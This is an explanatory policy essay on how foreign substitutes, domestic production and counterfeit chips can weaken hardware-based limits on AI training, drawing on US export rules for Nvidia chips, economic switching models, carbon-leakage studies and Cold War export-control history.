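# How foreign, home-made and counterfeit hardware can undo technology controls, and what this means for limits on AI training

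## What a hardware control is and how outside equipment gets round it

A hardware control is a rule that restricts a technology through the equipment it needs. It may limit who can buy the equipment, what the equipment can do, or how the owner may use it. US restrictions on selling AI chips to China are the best-known current example. AI chips are the processors that companies install in data centres to train and run large AI models.

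One of these chips is the H200, from the American firm Nvidia. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, set the terms on which a Chinese company could buy the chip. The seller had to apply for a licence, show that American customers would not wait longer for their own orders, and keep its shipments to China and Macau to at most half of what it shipped to users in the United States. The buyer had to screen its own customers. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. Tang and Tran explain in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that this testing brought the shipments through the United States, which let the government charge a 25 per cent tariff on chips that would otherwise have gone straight from Taiwan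 to China.

The same company could order an Ascend processor from Huawei, the Chinese electronics firm, with no American licence, laboratory, quota or tariff. Tang and Tran report that the H200 generally keeps an advantage in software, in the networking of large clusters and in performance per watt, and that the gap narrows where engineers have tuned a Chinese system closely. So the buyer was choosing between a better chip with conditions and a weaker one without them, and each further condition made the weaker one look a little better. (Nvidia stopped the licensed shipments in November 2026 and gave no public reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).)

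### The equipment

Nvidia designs the H200, but TSMC manufactures it, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, is the world's largest contract chipmaker. Chip factories are called fabs, and the machines inside them are chipmaking tools. The most important tool is the scanner, which Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, says prints tiny images into materials on silicon wafers. The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and come from the Dutch firm ASML.

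An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked and packaged beside the processor so that data reach it quickly. Nvidia's H200 has more of this memory than the earlier H100 and processes data faster, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes*. A government can therefore apply a control to the finished chip, its memory, the fab or the tools.

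A training run is the computation that produces a model: a cluster of chips works through a large body of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output fits. The unit of size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation (short for "floating-point operation"). To a first approximation,

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed reached in practice × seconds of running time.

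Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, at 40 per cent of their peak speed for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. The total is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. By the same formula, a weaker chip can stand in for a better one. Chips half as fast reach the same total if the developer installs twice as many or runs them for twice as long, though this takes more electricity, networking or time. Some rules use a training threshold, an amount of FLOP above which they apply to a model or its developer.

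For single chips, US rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP). It is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or about 16,000 TPP per chip.

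### Why governments regulate through chips

The usual case for controlling AI through hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power. People can easily copy data, algorithms and finished models and send them anywhere, but computing power depends on physical objects.

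Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make those objects good targets for regulation. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it often takes thousands of chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a seller can withhold them. They are quantifiable, so officials can count them and measure what they can do. Supply is concentrated, with a few firms dominating design, EUV scanners and fabrication, so a government that can give orders to those firms can reach almost every buyer.

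None of these advantages is permanent. If a capable supplier appears beyond the rule's reach, supply becomes less concentrated and the regulator loses much of its power to exclude users. Counterfeits make counts of hardware unreliable. Detection may also fail. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* suggests that China could hide large clusters at sites that already use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, although this is conjecture rather than a report of anything observed. Sastry and colleagues themselves list evasion and "decoupling" (the separation of one country's supply chain from another's) among the risks of governing through chips.

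Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) raises a different objection, that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and so need less hardware for a given result. Outside suppliers are a separate problem because they affect where a developer can get equipment, not how much it needs. The two problems compound, since a developer who needs fewer chips also needs fewer substitutes. Chatham House still includes limits on computing power in its proposal, as one layer among several.

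### Kinds of control and the ways round them

An export control forbids the sale of an item to foreign buyers or requires a license for it. It can apply far beyond the borders of the country that imposes it. US chip controls cover many chips that foreign fabs such as TSMC make with American technology. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that such a chip stays controlled even inside a foreign-made server.

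A domestic control applies within a government's own territory. Sastry and colleagues discuss one version, which requires cloud providers and AI developers to report the computing power they use for training. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister announced another in November 2026, which will require data centres there to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use.

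A built-in control is a feature in the chip or its firmware (the low-level software that runs the device) that reports, limits or stops certain uses. Location reporting is the version closest to adoption. Nvidia has software that can track where its processors are for US government audits, and Eastland reports that the company will require some data-centre customers outside the United States to use it. A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The definition in the March 2026 committee text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers periodic on-site audits as well as built-in controls, so the Commerce Department might choose a mechanism that requires no change to the chip.

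Buyers have three ways to get equipment that such rules do not reach.

The simplest way round a hardware control is to import an equivalent from an unregulated supplier, meaning a maker or seller that the rule doesn't reach. A Malaysian data-centre company that now needs a US licence for Nvidia chips might try Huawei chips instead. Under US law, a finding of "foreign availability" means that buyers can get a comparable item from non-US sources in quantities large enough to make a control ineffective. Buying from a supplier outside one rule can still carry legal risk under another. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risks violating US export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. That threat presumably deters a firm with American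 customers or banks more than one that does all its business in China.

A country can also make the equipment itself, which economists call import substitution. Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads, Alibaba and Baidu all compete with Nvidia inside China (Asianet Newsable, *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?*, 2025). Home production needs fabs, tools and memory as well as designs, which is why the United States controls those too.

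The remaining way round a control is a counterfeit chip, one that somebody sells or declares as something it is not. It might carry another chip's identity, or pass for a compliant model while lacking the required control feature. Counterfeits matter most where a rule depends on an inspector recognising a compliant chip. Under the H200 rule, for example, a laboratory compares processing performance, memory and connection speed with the figures in the licence application. The laboratory may test a sample it picks from the batch, and it tests before export, so it would not detect a swap after delivery.

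Smuggling is a separate matter, because the smuggler illegally delivers the genuine controlled item, which is what the buyer wants. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Remote rental is also separate, because a Chinese company that rents time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre uses the controlled product without importing it. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, may be involved in both. It sells computing power from Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies and is suspected of diverting chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

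The distinction affects both remedies and evidence. A location tracker in every Nvidia chip would help officials find a diverted H200 but would do nothing about Huawei's Ascend chips. Chatham House credits the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of competitive AI models, to efficient methods, while a US congressional committee concluded that the company had used restricted Nvidia chips. Both may be partly right, but neither account makes DeepSeek an example of success with substitute chips.

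### US rules on AI chips for China

- 7 October 2022: The Bureau placed advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, under licence for China. Converge Digest's *Summary of new U.S. multilateral controls on advanced semiconductors* (2022) lists the rest of the package, which covered supercomputers, chipmaking tools, and supplies for Chinese fabs making advanced chips.
- 17 October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended those rules. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes the main changes: a test of "performance density" (processing performance relative to chip area) in place of the speed of connections between chips, and licence requirements for 43 countries, to stop purchases through intermediaries.
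- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls again. High-bandwidth memory came under them at this point, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.
- January 2025: The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that sorted countries into tiers. On 13 May, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.
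- 9 April 2025: The government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip tailored to the Chinese market, as Nvidia (2025) disclosed in its quarterly results.
- July and August 2025: The government began issuing H20 licences, then announced that it would take 15 per cent of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China. Fortune (2025) reported in late August that no regulation to that effect had appeared.
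- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.
- 15 January 2026: The H200 rule took effect. For exports to China and Macau of chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, it replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained barred from China, as CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* confirmed in November.
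- June 2026: The Bureau issued guidance that the licence requirement follows companies with headquarters in China, Macau and other listed countries wherever in the world they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: A rule on remote access took effect. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) summarises it: exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies from China and the other listed countries. They also need one, with exceptions, for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. The rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

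Eastland reports that in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach three more measures to the annual defence bill, though none was yet law. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, the Chip Security Act would require tracking, and the Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking tools.

### What counts as evidence

A legal text establishes whom a rule covers and what it requires, but not whether anyone complies. An announcement establishes even less, as the 15 per cent share of 2025 illustrates. Leakage is the share of a restricted activity that moves to places or suppliers outside the rule instead of stopping. Economic theory can explain when leakage occurs and relate it to the price and quality of the substitute, but its size has to be measured.

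Historians can observe the outcomes of earlier controls on other technologies over decades, but it is unclear how far these apply to AI chips, since few of those technologies depended on such a narrow supply chain. Engineering studies can establish whether a skilled team could remove or fake a built-in control, and at what cost, but not how many buyers would go to the trouble. Designs for international agreements set out what inspectors would have to find and count, without showing that governments would let them in.

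Production estimates give a rough upper limit on what a country can make for itself, but they are often less reliable than they look. CSIS projected that China would make 1.9 million Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C chips over 2024 and 2025, and it expected China to conceal its manufacturing capacity and its yields (the share of chips that work). A count of chips also doesn't measure how good each one is.

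Observed purchases are the closest thing to a direct test, because they show what buyers did when they had a choice, but buyers can rarely choose freely. In 2026, China restricted imports of H200 chips while the United States was licensing their export, so low sales could mean that Chinese companies preferred domestic chips, or only that their government kept the American ones out.

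## How the price and quality of a substitute limit what a control can do

A company that needs computing power will put up with some trouble and expense to get a better chip, but how much depends on what else it can buy.

Suppose a compliant chip, meaning one sold under the control, costs P and delivers q units of useful computation over its life. The control adds a cost c per chip. Part of c arrives as a bill, such as a tariff, and part doesn't, such as months of delay or the worry that the next shipment will never come. A chip from an unregulated supplier costs F and delivers r units, and using it adds b per chip for rewriting software and running legal risks. (P and F should include the cost of electricity and networking.)

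A buyer who cares only about cost compares the two chips per unit of computation. The buyer leaves for the foreign chip when

(P + c)/q > (F + b)/r.

Solving for c gives the most that the control can cost before this buyer leaves:

c* = q(F + b)/r − P.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, the compliant chip costs $30,000 and delivers one unit of computation. The foreign chip costs $12,000, plus $4,000 for switching and legal risk.

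| Foreign chip delivers (r) | Foreign price (F) | Switching and legal risk (b) | Foreign cost per unit | Most the control can cost (c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $12,000 | $4,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.5 | $12,000 | $4,000 | $32,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.5 | $10,000 | $4,000 | $28,000 | −$2,000 |
| 0.5 | $12,000 | $8,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |

The foreign chip has a lower price, but at r = 0.4 it does so little work that the buyer will tolerate up to $10,000 of control cost before switching to it. A modest improvement to r = 0.5 cuts that limit to $2,000. If the foreign price then falls to $10,000, c* is negative and the buyer switches to the foreign chip even with no control.

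The margin is smaller than it looks from the list prices. The 25 per cent tariff on H200 chips bound for China would add $7,500 to the price of a $30,000 chip. A buyer would pay it in the case shown in the first row of the table, but would switch to a substitute in the second.

The last row shows that a government can also make the substitute less attractive. If it doubles b, for instance by threatening to prosecute users of the foreign chip, c* returns to $10,000. The threat has to be credible to each buyer, and b varies a lot between buyers, so in practice they would switch to the substitute a few at a time as c rose.

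An outright ban removes the compliant chip from the market, so the buyer's cost per unit rises from $30,000 to the price of the substitute. In the first row that is $40,000, or a third more. The US Department of Commerce's *Foreign Policy Export Controls*, a report to Congress on the controls for 1999, similarly judges most trade sanctions by how much they raise the price to the buyer, because the United States is the sole provider of very few products. According to the report, prices would probably not rise for trucks or personal computers, which have many makers, but would rise somewhat for power plants and commercial aircraft. The report cites "some evidence" of higher prices but gives no figures.

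### When the substitute is scarce

The formula shows which chip a buyer would prefer, but not whether the maker can supply it. If buyers want 200,000 foreign chips and the maker can produce only 20,000, buyers must accept the control or go without for the other 180,000. This matters for AI chips because, as Sastry and colleagues note, their supply chain is highly inelastic, so output responds little to price.

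Scarcity also changes F. A maker with more customers than chips can raise its price until buyers are indifferent, which happens at

F = r(P + c)/q − b.

With r = 0.5 and a control that costs $10,000, that price is $16,000. The other government's control lets the foreign maker collect $4,000 more per chip than in the example.

A small supply of foreign chips does little damage to a control meant to keep most buyers on compliant chips, but it can defeat a cap on dangerous training, which fails if even one buyer gathers enough chips. The 10,000-chip training run described earlier would need 20,000 foreign chips if they were half as fast. If a country's companies bought a million AI chips a year and only 20,000 were foreign, compliant chips would hold 98 per cent of the market, but a single developer that obtained all the foreign ones could still carry out the run.

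A control can also lose much of the market without any one firm being able to do the run alone. Suppose 400,000 of the million chips are foreign, but a thousand firms own 400 each. The control has lost 40 per cent of the market, and no firm has enough foreign chips for the run. But the firms might pool their chips, and a government could order them to. For a cap, market share therefore matters less than how much computation all the chips outside the rule could perform if somebody brought them together.

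### How denied buyers lower the rival's costs

So far we have assumed that the foreign chip's price and quality are fixed, but a control can change both, because buyers who can't get the controlled chip become the rival's customers. Their purchases fund the rival's research and its next factory, and filling their orders gives it practice.

Economists describe the effect of practice with a learning curve, in which unit cost falls by a fixed share s each time a maker's cumulative output doubles:

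cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − s)^n.

At a learning rate of 20 per cent, three doublings reduce the cost to about 51 per cent of the original (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

In chipmaking, much of the gain comes from higher yield. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90 per cent of a new chip's early output may be flawed, and that the failure rate can later drop below 10 per cent. If the cost of processing a batch stays the same, going from 10 working chips in 100 to 90 cuts the cost of each working chip by almost nine-tenths.

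Irwin and Klenow found an average learning rate of 20 per cent, using individual firms' quarterly shipments of seven generations of memory chip from 1974 to 1992. An older figure of 28 per cent, still widely repeated when they wrote, came from comparing average prices with total output for 1964–75 without accounting for anything else. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimated about 22 per cent from industry data for 2004 to 2019. Their figure is close to Irwin and Klenow's, but it depends on the assumptions of the market model they used to infer costs from prices. Both data sets end before the 2022 controls on AI chips.

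In the worked example, suppose the foreign chip stays at r = 0.4 and its price follows its cost. After three doublings of cumulative output, the price drops from $12,000 to $6,144, and c* falls from $10,000 to −$4,640. This overstates the danger somewhat, because the established maker is also learning and P should fall too. But a newcomer doubles its output sooner. Making another 100,000 chips doubles the total for a firm that has made 100,000, but adds only 1 per cent for a firm that has made ten million.

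Doubling cumulative output takes manufacturing capacity, however, which a limit on chipmaking tools can restrict. A maker that produces 100,000 chips in its first year and can't buy tools to expand would double its cumulative output by the end of its second year, again by the end of its fourth, and a third time only at the end of its eighth. If it could double its annual production each year, it would reach that eighth-year total early in its fourth year. So demand from denied buyers is worth much less to a maker that can't build the factories to meet it.

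Tool limits may also keep a maker on an older production process, and it is uncertain whether experience with that process would help with a newer one. Irwin and Klenow found that learning carried over between generations for only two of the seven memory chips they studied, and only weakly. Goldberg and colleagues, however, find that learning does carry over between technologies within the same factory.

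In both studies, learning crosses borders. In Irwin and Klenow's data, a firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one, whether that firm was foreign or domestic. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that the knowledge spreads through suppliers, engineers who change jobs, and customers who order from several manufacturers. Firms can close these channels. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, and this is how they explain why China has struggled to reach the frontier with policies much like those of its neighbours.

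A ban on chips alone therefore looks like the option most likely to backfire, since it sends customers to the rival supplier and leaves that supplier free to expand. Adding limits on tools and know-how works against that. Neither study estimates which effect is larger for AI chips.

### What carbon leakage measures

Climate economists have long studied a similar problem. When one country makes its factories pay for carbon emissions, some production may move to countries that don't, and emissions rise there. Economists call this carbon leakage. Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, give the standard definition:

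leakage rate = increase in emissions abroad ÷ reduction in emissions at home.

If a policy cuts emissions by 100 tonnes at home but raises them by 25 tonnes elsewhere, the leakage rate is 25 per cent. At 100 per cent, the policy does not reduce total emissions. The rate can also be negative if emissions elsewhere fall too, for example because foreign factories copy the cleaner technology.

Carbon prices have mostly been too low and too similar to show much, so Misch and Wingender studied changes in energy prices, which work similarly. They covered 21 sectors in 38 countries from 2005 to 2015 and estimated how higher energy prices at home affected a country's emissions and the carbon embodied in its trade. The average leakage rate was 25 per cent. It was about 7 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for 14 EU countries and the United Kingdom taken together.

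Size and openness explain most of the gap, because a country that sells mostly at home has less business to lose to foreign competitors. In the study's data, the carbon in US exports equals about 9 per cent of US emissions, compared with 52 per cent for Belgium, where the leakage rate is 35 per cent.

Other recent estimates based on observed trade are lower, although they cover different industries:

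- Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, examined 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries with a gravity model, a standard statistical method for explaining trade between pairs of countries. The median leakage rate was around 3 per cent and the average 14 per cent, because a minority of cases, such as basic metals, leaked far more than the rest.
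- Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024), in *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, put leakage through trade at around 13 per cent of the emission cuts in cement and steel. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure.

Simulations of whole economies produce a much wider spread. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, collected estimates from 25 modelling studies, which ranged from −8 to 90 per cent with a mean of 27. For Denmark alone, Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart (2020), in *Carbon leakage in a small open economy*, calculated that a national carbon tax would cause leakage of around 70 per cent, compared with Misch and Wingender's estimate of 24 per cent. The two estimates measure different things, because Beck and colleagues include the EU's climate policies in their model, whereas Misch and Wingender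 track the carbon in Denmark's trade and ignore how demand abroad responds.

Chen and colleagues also pooled studies of what happened after emissions trading began. They found no statistically significant effect on international trade, but only three studies qualified. Most of the research also covers years when the EU shielded vulnerable industries by giving them free permits. Across four studies of investment, firms under a trading system clearly put more of their investment in places it didn't cover. Some of this shift happened under Chinese pilot schemes where the carbon price averaged only about $5 a tonne.

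The same pattern seems plausible for chips. A company won't abandon a working factory or cluster over a modest cost, but it may build the next one elsewhere. If so, early sales figures would understate the eventual loss, because investment in a rival supply chain comes years before the chips it produces.

Electricity from a neighbouring state does exactly the same job as local electricity, so in the switching formula r equals q and b is close to zero. In one model that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage from California's trading system is 45 per cent. In their comparison of models, the leakage rate was nearly 5 percentage points lower for each additional 10 per cent of world emissions that a scheme covered. One study they review estimates that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28 per cent to 3 per cent if China, the main outside supplier, joined the EU's effort. Any marginal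 adjustment would reduce leakage far less in that model.

The percentages themselves don't apply to AI chips. A carbon price adds a modest cost to goods that foreign mills can already make, while a chip control may forbid the sale of something that almost nobody else makes. The harm from leaked chips also depends on who holds them, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it comes from. A carbon policy with 15 per cent leakage therefore keeps 85 per cent of its benefit, but a cap on training with the same leakage might keep nearly all of its benefit or none.

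### Charging imports at the border

The EU tries to prevent carbon leakage by charging imports for their carbon too. *The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms* (Clausing, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) explains the scheme. An importer of steel, for example, must buy certificates for the carbon emitted in making it, at the EU's own carbon price minus any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. European and foreign steel then carry the same carbon charge inside Europe. Importers began reporting emissions in October 2023, and the financial obligation started in January 2026.

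Clausing and colleagues simulated the aluminium and steel industries plant by plant. A European carbon tax of $100 a tonne cut world emissions by 17.1 million tonnes without a border charge and by 18.5 million with one, about 8 per cent more. The gain is small partly because plants with high emissions send their metal to other markets while cleaner plants supply Europe. These are simulations from a working paper that has already been revised, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact figures.

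A government could likewise charge for foreign chips that lack the required control. In the third row of the table, where c* was −$2,000, a charge of $3,000 per foreign chip would raise the foreign cost per unit from $28,000 to $34,000. Buyers would then tolerate a control that cost them up to $4,000.

The charge applies only to chips that cross the border, though, so the United States could tax a Huawei processor shipped to Texas but not one that stays in Shenzhen. It might try to tax foreign AI services according to the chips they run on. But while customs officers can weigh imported steel, they can't tell from a chatbot's answer which processor produced it.

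### Rules that spread through market access

A rule can drive buyers to substitutes, but in a large market it can also lead foreign makers to comply. If a chipmaker must include a control feature to sell in the United States or Europe, it may include the feature in every chip. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", after the many EU rules that companies follow worldwide. She gives five conditions for it: the market is large, its regulators can enforce their rules, they are willing to set strict ones, the rules apply to something that can't easily move elsewhere (consumers rather than capital, for example), and companies find it impractical or too costly to make a separate version for each market.

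An invented example illustrates the last condition. A chipmaker could earn $3,000 on each of 100,000 chips in the regulated market. The control feature costs $200 per chip, and designing a separate version for that market costs $50 million.

If the maker also sells 200,000 chips at home, putting the feature in every chip earns it $240 million in additional profit ($300 million less $60 million for the feature). Two designs would earn $230 million, so it chooses the single design. If it sells 900,000 at home, a single design earns only $100 million and two designs still earn $230 million, so it sells the controlled version abroad and the uncontrolled one at home. A maker with a big domestic market is therefore the least likely to apply another government's rule to the chips it sells at home. This assumes that its domestic customers don't mind the feature. If they do, the maker has even more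 reason to make two designs.

AI chips seem to meet the condition poorly, since Nvidia's H20 was a separate version for a single country. Chinese makers have an even weaker reason to comply, because Huawei gains nothing from adding a control feature while the US warning against using certain Ascend chips stands. A market can influence a foreign maker only if the maker has a real prospect of selling there, so a government that wants this influence has to be willing to let the maker in.

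Carbon policy offers some evidence that market access can change foreign rules. Clausing and colleagues note that China extended its carbon scheme to aluminium, cement and steel in March 2025, all industries that the EU border charge covers, and that other countries have named the charge as a reason for pricing carbon. The timing is consistent with the charge influencing China, but doesn't prove that it did. Their simulation suggests a weaker effect. Joining Europe's carbon tax would cost China $19.7 billion without border charges and $18.2 billion with them. China and Europe together would cut emissions by more than 330 million tonnes, but the border charge offsets only a small part of China's cost.

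### State orders, secrecy and software

The switching formula assumes that a company is free to choose and wants cheap computation, but neither is true of some of the most important buyers.

A government can order companies to buy domestic chips, and then they do so whatever c* is. It can also subsidise the domestic maker, which lowers F and raises output, so the maker moves along its learning curve sooner. Goldberg and colleagues find that subsidies are the main form of state support for chipmaking worldwide, and that China's are comparable to other countries' after adjusting for the size of its market. They also warn that Chinese support is especially hard to measure because much of it comes from local governments.

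Secrecy can matter more than price. For an ordinary company, a chip that reports its location is a small nuisance. A developer planning a forbidden training run could lose the whole project because of that report, and might pay several times the market rate for a chip that doesn't send one. The average buyer's c* is therefore a poor guide to how the developers that a training cap is meant to stop would behave.

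Software makes b depend on the size of the order. Much of the cost of switching is the one-time cost of rewriting a company's programs for the new chip, which the company can spread over all the chips it buys afterwards. A $40 million rewrite adds $4,000 per chip to an order of 10,000 but only $400 to an order of 100,000. With the other numbers from the table's second row, the larger buyer's c* is −$5,200 instead of $2,000. Large buyers can therefore switch first, and they are also the buyers able to attempt a very large training run.

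Once a buyer has switched, lock-in works in the opposite direction. If the whole $4,000 in the first row of the table is software cost, the buyer would have tolerated $10,000 of control cost before switching. If a ban forces the switch anyway and the government later lifts it, the foreign chip then costs this buyer $12,000/0.4, or $30,000 per unit, because the software has already been rewritten. Going back would cost $34,000 because the buyer would have to rewrite everything again, so the buyer stays with the foreign chip even after the ban ends.

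After the United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in 1998, exporters told the Department of Commerce that Indian companies had announced they would stop dealing with American firms and were "designing out" American parts. The exporters had an interest in saying so, but the department accepted that the practice could cost them sales well beyond the sanctioned country.

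## What happened to earlier controls when foreign equipment was available

Since 1977 the US Congress has told the government not to keep a national-security control on a product that the target country can freely get elsewhere, unless the President decides that security requires it. Even people who wanted stricter controls accepted this principle. The Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* (1985) argued for a tougher line on trade with the Soviet bloc, but granted that a control serves no purpose once a truly comparable product is available and nobody can cut off the supply. People have mostly argued about whether the foreign product is comparable and how much of it there is.

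### The legal test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* requires a claim of foreign availability to meet four conditions.

- Comparable quality: the foreign item has the characteristics that the US control list specifies. It also resembles the American item in function, technical approach, performance, service life and anything else that matters to the purpose of the control.
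- Available in fact: the target country makes the item itself or can get it from a third country.
- Non-US source: the supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- Sufficient quantity: there is enough of the item to make the control ineffective. For a list of countries that includes China and Russia, this means enough to meet the country's military needs, so that American sales would add little to its military potential.

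None of these conditions includes price, which mattered so much in the switching formula. The test also compares items one for one, so a chip too slow to meet the control list's specification can't be "comparable", even if two of them would do the work of one controlled chip. A control could therefore fail in practice even though the legal test could not be met.

The quantity condition can err in the other direction. Suppose a country's companies want 200,000 chips, its armed forces need 5,000 and its factories make 20,000. That supply would meet the condition, although the control would still leave most civilian buyers short of chips.

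Most claims of foreign availability come from exporters who find that foreign competitors can sell a similar product more freely, according to BIS's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance*. Officials accept catalogues, photographs, sales receipts, trade-fair exhibits and eyewitness accounts as evidence, though they usually want several kinds for each condition. BIS then makes a recommendation, and the Secretary of Commerce decides after hearing from the Departments of Defense and State.

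The President can override a positive finding for six months, and can extend that to eighteen. During this time the US government must negotiate with the supplier's government to end the supply. If the talks fail, BIS must remove the licence requirement. This procedure makes sense when the supplier is in a friendly third country, but much less so when the target country makes the item itself, since its government has no reason to agree to stop.

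The procedure covers only items that the United States controls for national security. The Bureau controls AI chips mainly under the heading "regional stability", so it is not clear that an exporter could use the procedure to challenge the limits on Nvidia's chips. The four conditions are still a useful checklist for judging a substitute.

### How the test worked in practice

The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (1988) that the Commerce Department had begun 35 assessments of foreign availability by July 1987 and finished nine. Two of the nine ended with the removal of a control, one on automatic saws for silicon wafers and the other on a type of infrared detector. In three more, Commerce decided that the existing rules had never required a licence. In the other four, it found no foreign availability.

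The nine finished cases took 16 months on average, with a median of 12, although they were meant to take 90 days. Congress had set that deadline for claims from official advisory committees, and Commerce had adopted it for other claims. Unfinished cases had been open for up to 47 months.

Much of the delay came from collecting evidence. Foreign companies regard production figures as trade secrets, and the office responsible had only 19 staff in May 1987. Commerce took a median of seven months to produce a first draft, and one draft took 28 months.

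The Defense Department then reviewed the draft. Commerce officials told GAO that Defense often disputed findings of foreign availability but had never disputed a finding that there was none. Commerce denied that it was reluctant to overrule Defense, but GAO concluded from the delays that it was. The departments also disagreed about how to share documents. Commerce offered to let Defense read the files at Commerce's offices, but Defense said it lacked the staff and wanted photocopies.

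These delays all tended to keep controls in place, whether or not they still worked. The audit is good evidence that the process was slow. But because the auditors did not judge whether individual findings were correct, it is weak evidence of how many controls foreign suppliers had made pointless.

In a more recent case, SEMI, the trade association for chip-equipment makers, claimed in July 2014 that China had its own source of plasma etching machines, which carve fine features into silicon wafers. Officials visited a Chinese company that made the machines and a Chinese fab that used one. In February 2015, a notice in the Federal Register (2015) announced that the Chinese machines met all four conditions.

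The government did not lift the control at once, because it had agreed to it through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls. It proposed that the group drop the item. In the meantime, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the machines eligible for a licence exception meant for civilian customers.

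Seven years later, the October 2022 rules restricted sales to China of equipment that BIS (2023) describes as essential for making advanced chips. The two decisions don't necessarily conflict, because a Chinese etching machine that matched the 2014 control list might not have been a substitute for the tools an advanced fab needed in 2022. A finding of foreign availability applies to one level of performance at one time, and the regulations let officials revisit it when conditions change.

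### Machine tools and the Cold War export committee

From 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, calls it a gentlemen's agreement. CoCom had no treaty and no penalties. Members had to agree unanimously on what to restrict and on any exceptions, and each government enforced the rules on its own companies.

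Some suppliers were outside CoCom's control from the start. Sweden, Austria and Switzerland were not members, and Wrubel describes them as both routes for diverted goods and direct sources of some products on the CoCom list. Members also had unequal reasons to comply, since trade with the Eastern bloc made up 1.7 per cent of American exports but between 2 and 6 per cent of the trade of the larger European countries.

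In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, asked the US government for permission to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The government refused because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry, then changed its mind when it learned that the Soviets could buy similar presses from France. CoCom also had to approve the sale, and it refused because France had never admitted to supplying comparable machines. Cyril Bath lost the sale, while the French manufacturer, which had not asked CoCom, kept its sales even though France was a member and the same rules applied to it.

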